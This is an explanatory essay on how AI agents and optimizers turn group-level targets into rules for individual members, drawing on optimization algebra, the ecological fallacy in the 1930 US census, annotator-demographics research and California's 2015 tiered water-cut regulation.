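# How AI agents turn goals for a whole population into one rule for every person

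## Goals for a group and rules for its members

A population-level goal is a target for a whole group, stated as a total, an average, a share or a count, such as "Cut average use by 10%." Governments and companies set themselves such targets, and they now also give them to AI agents, which are software systems that choose and take actions to pursue a goal. Nobody can act on an average directly. They can only act on units, the individual members of the population, which may be people, households, devices, conversations or the outputs of a model. A rule therefore has to determine what happens to each unit.

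Many different rules for a group's members can meet the same goal for the group. If ten households each use 100 litres of water a day, they have to save 100 litres a day between them to cut their average use by 10%. Every household can save 10 litres, or two households with leaking pipes can save 50 litres each while the other eight change nothing. Each household can also save an amount that suits its circumstances. One with a large lawn might save 40 litres, one about to replace an old washing machine 25, and others smaller amounts, while a family with a newborn saves nothing. Average use drops to 90 litres in every case, and a meter on the street's main pipe would show the same total.

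A uniform rule does the same thing to every unit, such as asking everybody to save 10 litres of water. A targeted rule treats units differently according to what the decision-maker knows about them, such as sending a plumber to the two leaking houses. Targeting can help where there is heterogeneity, meaning that units differ in need, cost, preference or response to an intervention. The elementary theory of optimization mostly predicts that optimizers (procedures that search for the action or rule that scores best on a stated objective) will lean towards targeted rules, although they are often suspected of leaning towards uniform ones.

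### Two readings of one target

Ordinary language is part of the trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) defines a predicate as distributive if its meaning guarantees that it holds of some things exactly when it holds of each of them. "Is on the table" is distributive because the apples are on the table exactly when each apple is. "Form a circle" is collective, since children can form a circle although no child forms one alone.

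Many predicates can apply either to a group as a whole or to each of its members. "Sumon and Frank built a boat", an example in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022), may describe one boat or two. Adding "together" or "each" makes the meaning clear, as *Plurals* (2014) points out for phrases like "lift a piano". "Two composers wrote nine symphonies", another example from *Plurals*, can mean nine symphonies altogether or nine from each composer, a total of 18.

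The ambiguity is harder to spot with a percentage, because the same figure appears in both readings. "The households must cut their use by 10%" can mean that their combined use must fall by a tenth (collective) or that each household's use must (distributive). The word "average" in the original target shows that the collective reading is meant, but it is still easy to confuse the two.

The fallacy of division is the mistake of inferring that what is true of a whole is true of its parts, as in "The street cut its water use by 10%, so the family at number 7 cut theirs by 10%." The ecological fallacy is a related mistake in statistics, in which someone draws conclusions about individuals from figures that describe only groups. The same mistake with goals turns "the group must cut 10%" into "each member must cut 10%".

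That replacement is hard to notice because following the individual rule does achieve the group goal. If each household cuts its water use by 10%, the total falls by 10%, and anyone who watches only the total will see a success. But unequal cuts could also reach the target. Requiring equal cuts burdens the households for which 10% is a hard cut, and average water use doesn't measure that burden.

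Targets about shares work differently. Suppose half the members of a committee should be new. No single member can be half new, so the target can't be restated as a goal for each member. A rule that fixes the same outcome for every seat misses the target, because it produces a committee of all new members or all returning ones.

An agent can also arrive at a uniform rule without misreading the target. It could correctly treat the target as a condition on the total and, in principle, still calculate equal shares, depending on what the cuts cost.

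### The cheapest way to meet a total

Let there be *n* units, numbered 1 to *n*. Write xᵢ for the size of the intervention on unit *i*, here the amount that unit *i* cuts, and cᵢ(xᵢ) for the cost or harm this does. The target *T* applies to the sum and to nothing else:

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = T

An optimizer that minimizes total harm searches for nonnegative amounts that satisfy this equation and make c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₙ(xₙ) as small as possible. An equal split sets xᵢ = T/n for everyone. Goals for averages fit the same form, because cutting an average by 10% also cuts the sum by 10% if the membership stays fixed.

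When people cut their use of water or energy, the first savings are usually easier than the last. Marginal cost, the cost of one further unit of cutting, therefore rises as the cut grows. Suppose two people, A and B, must cut 12 units between them, and a cut of x has a cost of x² for A and 3x² for B. If each cuts 6, the cost is 36 for A and 108 for B, or 144 in total. A's marginal cost is then 2 × 6 = 12 and B's is 6 × 6 = 36, so moving a little of the cut from B to A saves B about three times what it adds to A's cost. Moving more keeps lowering the total until the two marginal costs are equal. This happens when twice A's cut equals six times B's, so A must cut three times as much as B, or 9 units to B's 3. The total cost is then 81 + 27 = 108, and both marginal costs are 18.

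The same reasoning works for any number of units. At the optimum, every unit that cuts anything has the same marginal cost. If each unit *i* has a cost of the form aᵢxᵢ², its cut should be proportional to 1/aᵢ. The cuts are equal only if all units have the same marginal cost when each cuts T/n, which in practice means that the units are alike.

Economists worked this out for pollution. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, imagined a city that decides to halve the sulfur dioxide in its air. Ordering every factory to halve its emissions would be very expensive if the marginal cost of doing so at factory A were a tenth of the cost at factory B, and A should cut far more than B. Baumol and Oates conceded that a regulator could hardly compute the right quotas, because that would take detailed knowledge of every polluter's costs. They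 proposed a single tax per unit of emissions, raised until the total has fallen by half. Each factory cuts until a further cut would cost more than the tax, which makes marginal costs equal without anyone calculating them. In the two-person example, a charge of 18 per unit makes A stop at 9 and B at 3.

The tax is itself a uniform rule, since every factory faces the same rate, and the variety comes from the factories' responses. Whether a rule counts as uniform therefore depends on whether one looks at what it imposes or at what happens to each unit as a result. On the size of the saving, Baumol and Oates could cite one case with comparable figures, a calculation by Kneese and Bower in which uniform taxes would have reached a given water quality at about half the cost of direct controls. The direction of the effect follows from the algebra, but this calculation is thin evidence for its typical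 size, because it is a single case from the early years of the field and direct controls are a wider class than equal cuts.

The result is very different when marginal costs are constant. Suppose each unit of cutting costs A 1 and B 3, however much they have already cut. Moving a unit from B to A then always saves 2, so A ends up doing all 12 units of cutting.

| Cut by A | Cut by B | Total cost if costs are x² and 3x² | Total cost if costs are 1 and 3 per unit |
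|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 144 | 24 |
| 9 | 3 | 108 | 18 |
| 12 | 0 | 144 | 12 |

The optimizer stops assigning cuts to A only when A reaches its limit. If A can cut no more than 8, the optimizer takes those 8 from A and the remaining 4 from B. With many units, it uses the cheapest one up to its limit, then the next cheapest, and leaves the rest alone.

Both results assume that a unit of harm counts the same whoever bears it, so the objective adds the harm to A and the harm to B. If cuts to A add little to the total because A is poor and cannot object, minimizing the total still puts the burden on A. An optimizer can avoid waste by exploiting differences between people, but the result can be unjust.

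Sometimes the best plan treats even identical units differently. When each further repair in a house costs less than the one before, for instance because the plumber's visit is the main expense, doing all the work in a few houses costs less than doing a little in each, even if the houses are identical. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, derived a general condition of this kind for teams of interchangeable agents that divide their effort among several tasks. In their model, the agents' efforts on each task determine a score for that task, and the task scores determine the team's reward. If spreading the same total effort more evenly across agents never lowers a task's score, a team whose agents all behave identically can do as well as any other. If spreading it less evenly always raises the score, and the team's reward grows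 with every task score, a team of specialists always does better, unless identical agents can do their best only by all putting their entire effort into a single task.

A small game shows the size of the effect. Four agents face four tasks. Each task's score is the largest effort that any one agent gives it, and the team's score is the lowest of the four. If the agents must all behave the same, the best they can do is put a quarter of their effort into each task, which gives the team 0.25, while four agents that each specialize in a different task score 1. When Amir and colleagues trained agents on this game, the learned advantage from specializing matched the predicted 0.75. By contrast, if a goal gives a reward only when all agents reach it together, the optimizer should find identical behaviour.

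### Goals that count members past a line

Many public targets count how many cases meet a threshold, such as patients seen within four hours, pupils who pass, or families above the poverty line. Unit *i* needs some amount dᵢ to reach the threshold. The count rises only if the unit receives at least dᵢ, and anything beyond that has no effect. An optimizer with a limited budget therefore starts with the units nearest the threshold, where dᵢ is smallest.

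Schools in Chicago behaved much as this predicts. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied test scores there after the introduction of a district programme in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind law in 2002, both of which judged schools by how many students reached a proficiency standard. Students with middling scores made noticeable gains in reading and mathematics, but the weakest students did not.

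The theory behind the pattern comes from work on poverty. Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, asked how a government should spend a fixed budget to minimize poverty if it can give any sum to any poor person. The answer depends on how poverty is measured. To minimize the headcount, the number of people below the poverty line, the government should give everything to the richest of the poor. To minimize the total shortfall, the sum of the amounts by which people fall below the line, it can divide the money among the poor in any way, as long as nobody gets more than they need to reach the line. To minimize a measure that raises each shortfall to a power greater than one, such as by squaring it, the government should give the money to the poorest, because such measures give extra weight to deep poverty.

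An example from Bourguignon and Fields has ten poor people and a poverty line of $20. One person has $0.10, eight have $10 each, and one has $19.90. The budget is $10.10, just enough to lift two people to the line. Bourguignon and Fields compared three ways of spending it by the Sen index, which the economist Amartya Sen devised to combine the headcount, the average shortfall and the inequality among the poor. The same incomes can also be used to compare the three ways by the simpler measures, and to compare them with a uniform rule that gives everyone $1.01.

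| Use of the $10.10 | People still poor | Total shortfall | Sum of squared shortfalls | Sen index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 10 | $100.00 | 1,196 | 0.0589 |
| Richest two lifted to the line | 8 | $89.90 | 1,096 | 0.0493 |
| Poorest nine brought level | 10 | $89.90 | 896 | 0.0494 |
| Richest one lifted, the rest spent on the poorest | 9 | $89.90 | 898 | 0.0450 |
| $1.01 to each person | 9 | $90.81 | 1,003 | 0.0498 |

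Each measure of poverty in the table gives a different best option or a tie, and the equal grant is not the best by any of them. The equal grant also wastes money, because the person with $19.90 gets 91 cents more than they need to reach the poverty line. This comparison assumes that the government can see each person's income. Without that assumption, the equal grant looks much better.

### Where uniformity comes from

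If each further change in a person is harder to achieve than the last, optimization spreads the burden across people, but unequally unless they are alike. If the difficulty stays constant, optimization concentrates the burden, and if the goal depends on people reaching a threshold, effort goes to whoever is closest to it. Optimization alone therefore doesn't make an agent treat different people the same way. When an agent does so, something else about its situation must be the cause, and there are five likely candidates.

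A uniform rule can be the correct choice when the agent has no information that tells the group's members apart. Suppose two people must make cuts totalling 12 units. A cut of x units costs one of them x² and the other 3x², but the planner has no idea which is which. Equal cuts of 6 cost 144 in total. Cuts of 9 and 3 cost 108 if the planner guesses right and 252 if not, an average of 180. Lack of information favours equal cuts only when marginal costs rise. With constant costs of 1 and 3 per unit, every division has the same expected cost of 24.

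Another candidate is scoring one unit at a time. A pointwise reward is a training score given to each output or decision on its own, so it cannot reflect that a cut of 9 by A lets B cut only 3.

The objective may also contain a penalty on differences between units, often in the name of fairness. *Equity and Selective Pollution Abatement Procedures* describes equal percentage cuts by all polluters as a popular notion of equity, and reports that they lose substantial efficiency in a hypothetical example based on data from Knox County, Tennessee. How uniform the optimizer's solution is depends on the weight somebody gives the penalty. If k times the squared difference between the two cuts is added to the costs of A and B, the best cut for A becomes (9 + 6k)/(1 + k). This is 9 when k is 0 and 7.5 when k is 1, and it approaches 6 as k grows. The penalty can be deliberate, and where people resent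 unequal burdens, it may measure a real harm.

A rule may be able to specify only one action, like a speed limit that must be the same on every road. The optimizer then searches over a single number x. The target requires 2x = 12, so even the best optimizer will return 6.

Designers may copy one rule to many agents. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows how much reward this can lose when the agents need to split into two groups. In its example, an even number *n* of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team receives a reward of 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and receives nothing otherwise. Agents with separate rules can get the reward every time. If the agents share one rule and can't tell which half they belong to, the best they can do is each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability.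 Their chance of getting the reward is then 2/2ⁿ, which is 1/2 for two agents and 1/512 for ten.

Copied rules do badly in this game because only two exact patterns count as success. If any even split counted, ten coin-tossing agents would succeed about 25% of the time. If the target were merely a share close to one half, a large population would usually meet it. With 10,000 agents, the share is within one percentage point of a half about 95% of the time. A copied rule that includes some chance can therefore produce variety, but not coordination. Agents that share a rule can also act differently when they observe different things. Amir and colleagues found that agents running the same neural network could specialize once they could sense one another, and the advantage of giving each agent its own network disappeared.

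Uniformity can also remain in settings that people don't think of as rules, such as a limit on training updates. HATRPO, the training method that Kuba and colleagues proposed as a remedy, gives every agent its own policy but limits how far a policy may move in one training step. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) criticizes HATRPO for applying the same limit to each agent separately, although agents differ in how much they have to learn and how much they matter to the team. In a game with four agents, where the full reward comes only if all four choose 1, the agents early in the order receive a learning signal first and need large changes, while the later ones barely move and hold back the whole team. The paper instead proposes a joint limit on the agents' combined change, so that the method can allow more movement where it helps most.

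## What the 1930 US census could not say about individuals

For decades, sociologists drew conclusions about individuals from figures for whole areas. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) listed well-known studies of voting, crime, school attendance and birth rates that did this by correlating percentages across districts, cities or states. The researchers wanted to know how individuals behaved but had figures only for areas. Robinson's paper became the classic demonstration of the ecological fallacy, which got its name in 1958.

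Robinson used the 1930 US census, which had figures for individuals as well as areas. Among the 97 million people aged ten and over, 16.3% of Black people and 2.7% of white people were illiterate. For individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Robinson then correlated the percentage of each state's residents who were Black with the percentage who were illiterate, and got 0.773. Across the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions, the correlation was 0.946.

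Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the US (9.9% against 3.1%), but states with more immigrants had less illiteracy.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, and corrected his correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy from −0.53 to −0.46. The correlation among individuals still has the opposite sign. Anyone who had only the state figures might have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than people born in the US.

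### How grouping reverses a correlation

Two imaginary states with 1,000 residents each show how this can happen.

| | Immigrants | Illiterate immigrants | Natives | Illiterate natives | Illiterate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 200 | 24 (12%) | 800 | 16 (2%) | 40 (4.0%) |
| State B | 50 | 6 (12%) | 950 | 76 (8%) | 82 (8.2%) |

In both states, immigrants are more often illiterate than natives. State A has four times as many immigrants as State B but less than half as much illiteracy, because its natives are far more literate and make up most of the population. In the United States, immigrants similarly tended to settle in states with more literate natives.

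The percentages for an area depend only on its totals, and many different combinations of individuals fit the same totals. New England had 6.7 million residents aged ten and over, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Of the Black residents, 4,000 were illiterate, but those totals would be the same if none or all of them had been.

Robinson also worked out how the correlations depend on one another. Let r be the correlation for all individuals, w the average correlation among individuals within the same area, and g the correlation between the areas' percentages. Let a and b measure how strongly each of the two properties clusters by area, from 0 if its percentage is the same everywhere to 1 if everyone in an area is alike. Robinson's equation can then take this form:

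r = ab·g + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))·w

When clustering is weak, g has little weight in the equation and can be very far from r. If a and b are both 0.2, then r = 0.04g + 0.96w. With r at 0.118, as it was for foreign birth, and w at 0.145, g has to be about −0.53. A modest difference between w and r is enough to make g large and give it the wrong sign.

The sign can flip this way only if the correlation within areas (w) is larger than the correlation in the whole population (r). Robinson wrote that w was no larger than r in all the available evidence, so the birthplace example is an exception to that generalization.

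The equation also explains why both correlations were stronger for divisions than for states. Larger areas have more mixed populations, which makes a and b smaller, so g has to be further from zero to have the same effect on r. Merging areas also raises w, which has the opposite effect on g, but Robinson found that the change in clustering matters more. An analyst can therefore get a stronger correlation from the same people by grouping them into larger areas.

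### What totals do allow

Totals still rule out some possibilities. In 1953, Duncan and Davis, two sociologists at the University of Chicago, published a way to calculate the highest and lowest rates a group could have. *Information in Ecological Inference* (King, Rosen and Tanner, 2004) gives a simple example: if 87 people voted in a precinct with 150 Black residents, between 0 and 87 of those residents voted.

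Suppose a district has 60 old residents and 40 young ones, and 50 of the 100 use some public service. If every young resident uses it, the other 10 users must be old. If no young resident uses it, all 50 users are old. So between 17% (10/60) and 83% (50/60) of the old residents use the service, while the share of young residents who use it could be anything from 0 to 100%.

In general, if a group makes up a share X of the population and a share T of the population uses the service, the group's rate lies between these limits:

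- lowest: (T − (1 − X))/X, or 0 if that is negative
- highest: T/X, or 1 if that is greater than 1

These limits require only correct data, not assumptions about behaviour. The two groups' rates also constrain each other, because every extra old user means one fewer young user. If take-up is 17% among the old, it must be 100% among the young.

Suppose that an AI system has to raise take-up among the old and sees only the district's totals. These show 50 non-users, but are consistent with take-up among the old of anywhere from 17% to 83%. If it is 17%, all 50 non-users are old, and a programme of home visits to old people could win over many of them. If it is 83%, only 10 are old, and the visits would mostly go to people who already use the service. If the system assumed that old people use the service at the district's average rate of 50%, it would be picking one point in this wide range.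 The system would do better to check whether its plan makes sense at both ends of the range and, if not, to survey some old residents first.

The range is narrower where nearly everyone belongs to one group. If 95% of a district's residents were old and half of all residents used the service, between 47% and 53% of the old residents must have used it. In a real precinct that King and colleagues describe, 88% of voting-age residents were Black and 19% of all voting-age residents voted. These figures narrow Black turnout to a range of about 14 percentage points, but white turnout could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

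To get a single estimate rather than a range, analysts have to assume something about behaviour. In 1953, the statistician Leo Goodman proposed plotting many districts on a graph, fitting a straight line, and extending it to an imaginary district where everyone belongs to the group being studied. This works if each group's average behaviour doesn't vary with its share of the local population. Otherwise, the answer can be impossible. In the example of the two imaginary states, the line falls from 8.2% illiteracy where 5% of people are immigrants to 4.0% where 20% are. Extended to a state made up entirely of immigrants, it gives an illiteracy rate of −18%. King and colleagues report that impossible estimates like this are common in real applications.

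The same method can succeed in one place and fail in another. In *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) compared county votes in two neighbouring states for George Wallace, the segregationist candidate for US president in 1968. In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with more Black residents, which correctly suggests that Black people did not support him. In North Carolina, he did better in such counties, which wrongly suggests that they did. In a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for Wallace. He did better in North Carolina's heavily Black counties because white voters there supported him more.

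Better methods help to a limited extent. In *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) tightened Duncan and Davis's limits using a weaker assumption, which lets a group's behaviour change steadily with its share of the local population. They collected 459 data sets with known true answers. In the real data sets that met their conditions, the new range was about 45% narrower on average and contained the true answer more than 97% of the time.

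Kuriwaki and McCartan show that analysts can also get a correct single estimate if they control for every local difference related to both a group's share and how its members behave, but analysts may not have the data to do so. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested the main methods on elections with known results, and all the methods tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups vote. One reason is that Black voters in mostly Black neighbourhoods disproportionately influence the estimate for Black voters in general. US courts hear such estimates in voting rights cases. A system that relied on them to choose whom to target would tend to overstate the differences between groups and understate those within each group.

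### Groups can matter too

Many researchers concluded from Robinson's work that they should study only individuals. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) argued that this is also a mistake, which they called the individualistic fallacy. They reanalyzed the 1930 census with a multilevel model, which estimates the influence of people's own characteristics and of the state they live in at the same time. The model included each person's race and birthplace, and whether their state had Jim Crow laws that segregated schools by race.

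The mix of races and birthplaces in each state could not explain the large differences in illiteracy between states. Once the model accounted for those differences, the link between an individual's race or birthplace and illiteracy was considerably weaker. Illiteracy was higher where the law segregated schools, and the effect was strongest for Black people. According to Harvard Medical School's account of the work, white people in those states were also more often illiterate, and Robinson's figures came from a census page just two pages before the data on how much illiteracy varied by state.

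So even the correct individual correlation of 0.203 can mislead, because it partly reflects where Black Americans lived and what the law there did to their schooling. An analyst who looked only at individuals might offer each person reading lessons and never think of changing the law. The evidence about the laws is weaker, since a model with these few predictors can't separate segregation from other things the segregated states had in common, such as poverty. But a state's circumstances can still affect everyone in it. Researchers in some fields have been slow to accept this. In medicine, according to *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation*, "ecological fallacy" has become shorthand for doubting any measure that describes an area, and many papers list it as a limitation even when they use multilevel models.

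A group average can also be better than no information. When estimating each person's chance of being illiterate in 1930, using 16.3% for Black people and 2.7% for white people is more accurate than using the national figure of 4.0% for everyone. But it reduces the average squared error by only about 4%, which is the square of the correlation between race and illiteracy. Knowing someone's race doesn't help at all with a yes-or-no guess, because "literate" is the best guess for everyone.

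The same averages could help a literacy programme decide where to look, since a random group of 1,000 Black people would include about 163 who could not read, compared with about 27 in 1,000 white people. But they would be a bad basis for deciding whom to admit. A programme for Black people alone would have turned away most illiterate people, because 61% of them were white.

### Predicting people's judgements from their demographics

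Developers of language models face a similar temptation when they teach a model to recognize offensive or toxic comments. They pay annotators to label examples, and the annotators often disagree, partly along lines of age, gender or background. It seems natural to expect that a model could predict a person's labels better if it were given these details about them.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 5,002 annotators in the United States, who gave 111,780 labels to 22,360 social media comments. Their basic model combined RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards, with a separate final layer for each annotator, which learned from that person's labels. A second version added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. In a third version, they kept the group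 layers but shuffled the annotators among the groups at random, to check whether any gain came from the demographics or just from the larger model.

The demographics made no significant difference. On an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100, the basic model scored 62.2 for women, the model with real gender groups 62.3 and the one with shuffled groups 62.4. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6.

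This was a hard test for demographics, because the basic model had already learned from each annotator's own labels, about 22 per person. Age may help little in predicting someone's judgements once 20 of them are known, yet still help when none are. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledged that group attributes can serve as a starting estimate, and that they had tried only one attribute at a time.

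Later work has mostly supported the idea that a person's own record is the better guide. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) cites two 2025 papers as finding that raters' demographics predict their judgements less well than their past labels or values do. One of these is *Beyond Demographics* (2025), a follow-up in which Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned large language models to predict individuals' judgements. Developers can also prompt a model to answer as a woman in her thirties would, for example. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* reports that studies of such prompts have found mixed effects, which depend on the wording and are sometimes harmful.

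The case for using demographics is stronger, though, when a person has no record. Combining attributes may also help. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) disputes the 2023 conclusion and finds that richer combinations of attributes contribute substantially to explaining why annotators differ.

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that the results conflict because demographics help little in predicting one person's judgement but much more in predicting an average. They used three data sets in which many annotators had judged whether the same texts were offensive. Some models received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographic profile, and a third set had to reason about how someone with that profile might react before answering. Wang and colleagues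 prompted nine models and trained four, then compared the predictions with individual judgements, with the average for each demographic group and with the average for all annotators.

| Models | Information used | Accuracy for individuals | Squared error for groups | Squared error for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Text only | 0.587 | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Prompted | Text and profile | 0.589 | 0.230 | 0.132 |
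| Prompted | Text, profile and reasoning | 0.588 | 0.235 | 0.128 |
| Trained | Text only | 0.583 | 0.198 | 0.120 |
| Trained | Text and profile | 0.580 | 0.179 | 0.095 |
| Trained | Text, profile and reasoning | 0.565 | 0.181 | 0.075 |

Accuracy for individuals barely changed, and it fell slightly in the trained models. On a second measure, prompted models that reasoned about the profile improved a little, from 0.410 to 0.426. Errors in the averages fell much more.

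Wang and colleagues explain this with the statistics of averaging. People's judgements vary for personal reasons that no demographic profile can predict, and the error from this variation shrinks in proportion to the number of people averaged. Suppose it adds 0.20 to the squared error for one person, and demographic information cuts the rest of the error from 0.04 to 0.02. For one person, the total error falls from 0.24 to 0.22, or by 8%. In an average of 80 people, personal variation adds only 0.0025, so the same information cuts the total error from 0.0425 to 0.0225, or by 47%. In the three data sets, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text.

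Some of the improvement may come simply from the model varying its answers. A model that sees only the text has no reason to answer differently for different annotators. If it gives the same yes-or-no answer every time, it predicts that either everyone or nobody will find the text offensive. When the public is divided, almost any variation in the model's answers, even for bad reasons, would bring its average closer to the public's.

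Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, predicted public opinion more accurately by accounting for differences within groups as well as between them. Their method uses public statistics to divide a country's population into demographic groups, has a language model write several viewpoints for each group, and averages the answers that follow from them. In tests on surveys from 131 countries, the gap between predicted and real answers was 8.4% to 26.4% smaller than with an earlier method that gives each broad community a single set of predicted answers.

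The method worked slightly better overall when every group counted equally than when larger groups counted for more. Weighting groups by size should have worked better if the predictions for each group and the estimates of group size had been accurate. Wu and colleagues found that the errors were larger for the groups with more weight. A good prediction for a country therefore doesn't show that the predictions for its groups are good.

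A model can be right about a whole population and wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts correctly that half the population prefers A, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic attributes most defensible for defining whose views a model should reflect and for checking its results for each group, not for assuming that all members of a group share one view.

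## California's 25% cut in urban water use, 2015

On April 1, 2015, in the fourth year of a severe drought, Governor Jerry Brown ordered a 25% cut in California's urban use of drinking water, compared with 2013. The mountain snow that refills the state's reservoirs held 5% of its average water for the date, according to the State Water Board's *Notice of Proposed Emergency Regulation Implementing the 25% Conservation Standard* (2015). The cut was to last until February 2016. It did not cover farms, which use about three quarters of the state's water and faced separate cutbacks.

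Brown set the 25% target for the state as a whole, not for each town. According to the State Water Board's *Prohibition of Activities and Mandatory Actions During Drought Emergency*, he told the board, which is the state's water regulator, to require proportionally larger cuts from areas that used more water per person. The board passed the target on to 411 large water suppliers, which served about 90% of the population, and each supplier then decided what to ask of its customers.

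### From four tiers to nine

The board published a first draft within a week. The draft sorted suppliers into four tiers by water use per resident, with required cuts of 10%, 20%, 25% and 35%. Circle of Blue, a news organization that covers water, counted 18 suppliers in the lowest tier and 135 in the highest.

The draft drew more than 250 comments. The Week's *California water board issues revised drought regulations plan* reported that officials from cities that had started saving water before the order were frustrated with it. Another problem was that two suppliers with almost identical use could fall into different tiers, so that one had to cut 25% and the other 35%. If both had used about 100 gallons per person, the one that used slightly more would have had to get down to about 65 gallons, while the other could stop at about 75.

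The law firm Hanson Bridgett described the nine tiers in the board's second draft as a way to narrow such gaps (*SWRCB Issues Draft Regulations to Achieve 25% Water Use Reduction*, 2015). The board adopted its regulation in May.

| Residential use per person per day, July to September 2014 | Suppliers | Required cut |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for suppliers with ample reserves | 0 | 4% |
| Under 65 gallons | 23 | 8% |
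| 65 to 79.9 | 24 | 12% |
| 80 to 94.9 | 44 | 16% |
| 95 to 109.9 | 51 | 20% |
| 110 to 129.9 | 48 | 24% |
| 130 to 169.9 | 82 | 28% |
| 170 to 214.9 | 54 | 32% |
| 215 to 612 | 85 | 36% |

The board used summer figures because people water their gardens in summer, and it expected most of the savings to come from gardens. A supplier that had saved water before the drought would have lower use per head, and so a smaller cut. Commenters had also asked the board to consider climate, lot size, density and income, but the tiers did not directly account for these. A hot inland town and a cool coastal one with the same use per head had to cut by the same percentage. When the board extended the regulation in February 2016, it made some allowance for climate, population growth, and investment in recycled or desalinated water.

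Suppliers could choose how to reach their standards. The board's notice gives the example of the Smiths, a family of three who use 210 gallons a day, 45 of them on a small yard. Their district has to cut 12%, but a factory there uses 20% of the water and can't use less, so the residents have to cut 15%. The Joneses, a family of four in a district with higher water use, use 1,200 gallons a day, 900 of them on a large yard with grass and fruit trees. Their district has to cut 32%, but a golf course and small businesses can cut more, so the residents have to cut only 30%.

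A family's obligations therefore depended on its neighbours and local industry as well as its own habits. A flat with no garden in a town of large lawns came under a 36% order unless its supplier exempted it. The tiers varied the required cut by supplier, but suppliers did not have to vary it by household.

### Just short of the target

Californians used 23.9% less water between June 2015 and February 2016 than in the same months of 2013, according to the State Water Board (2016). Water News Network's *Valley water savers rejoice* reported a saving of 24.5% over the 12 months to May 2016. The saving was about 9% in the year before the order, when the rules were weaker.

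Savings reached 31.4% in July 2015 but only 12.0% the following February, when there was less garden watering to cut. The board judged each supplier on its cumulative savings since June, so large summer savings could offset small winter ones. Statewide savings could also be high while some suppliers missed their standards. In May 2016, residential use was 28% lower than in May 2013, but 7 of 21 suppliers in the central San Joaquin Valley fell short.

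These figures don't measure how much of the saving the tiers caused. Suppliers introduced watering limits, surcharges and publicity campaigns at the same time, and no comparable state tried an equal 25% cut under the same conditions.

After a wetter winter, the board let suppliers set their own standards from June 2016. Each could submit a "stress test", a forecast of its supply and demand if the next three years were dry. A supplier that expected to be 12% short had to cut 12%. Of the 379 suppliers that submitted tests, 36 forecast a shortage, according to the State Water Board (2016). The other 343 forecast none, so they had no required cut, and the 32 suppliers that submitted nothing kept their old standards. Montecito, near Santa Barbara, set itself a 31% cut, while Los Angeles had none.

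This replaced the statewide goal with a separate goal for each supplier to avoid running out of water. It rewarded suppliers that had invested in storage or recycling, but it also let suppliers assess themselves. The board's staff helped clarify unclear forecasts but did not independently verify them. Tracy Quinn of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that a supplier could plan to use all its water, including emergency reserves, and still not have to order any savings. The suppliers' association replied that those with a 0% standard were well prepared, and that 160 suppliers still had voluntary targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Most water agencies can ease up on conservation under new standards* (2016) covered both views and noted that Beverly Hills kept a 30% cut although the state no longer required one.

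Water savings fell from 26.2% in September 2015 to 18.3% in September 2016, according to the State Water Board's *Statewide Water Savings Top 18 Percent in September* (2016). Some of that drop would probably have happened even if the mandates had stayed, because people knew the drought had eased. But most of the saving continued after most of the mandates ended.

### Four ways to divide the same cut

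The Smiths and the Joneses together use 1,410 gallons a day, so a 25% cut would save about 353 gallons a day. The table shows how four designs would divide that saving between them. The tiered design keeps the two-to-one ratio of the board's example, with the amounts scaled down to meet the same target.

| Design | Smiths' cut | Joneses' cut |
|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage | 53 gallons (25%) | 300 gallons (25%) |
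| Tiers by use per head | 28 gallons (13.5%) | 324 gallons (27%) |
| Allowance of 212 gallons per head | None | 353 gallons (29%) |
| Price about 2.9 times as high | 26 gallons (12%) | 327 gallons (27%) |

An equal percentage cut is hardest on people who already use little water. If the Smiths stopped watering their yard entirely, they would still have to save another 8 gallons indoors, while the Joneses could meet their share by using a third less water on their garden. An equal percentage also penalizes households that cut back earlier. A household that went from 400 gallons to 300 before 2013 would have to get down to 225, while an identical neighbour still using 400 would only have to get down to 300.

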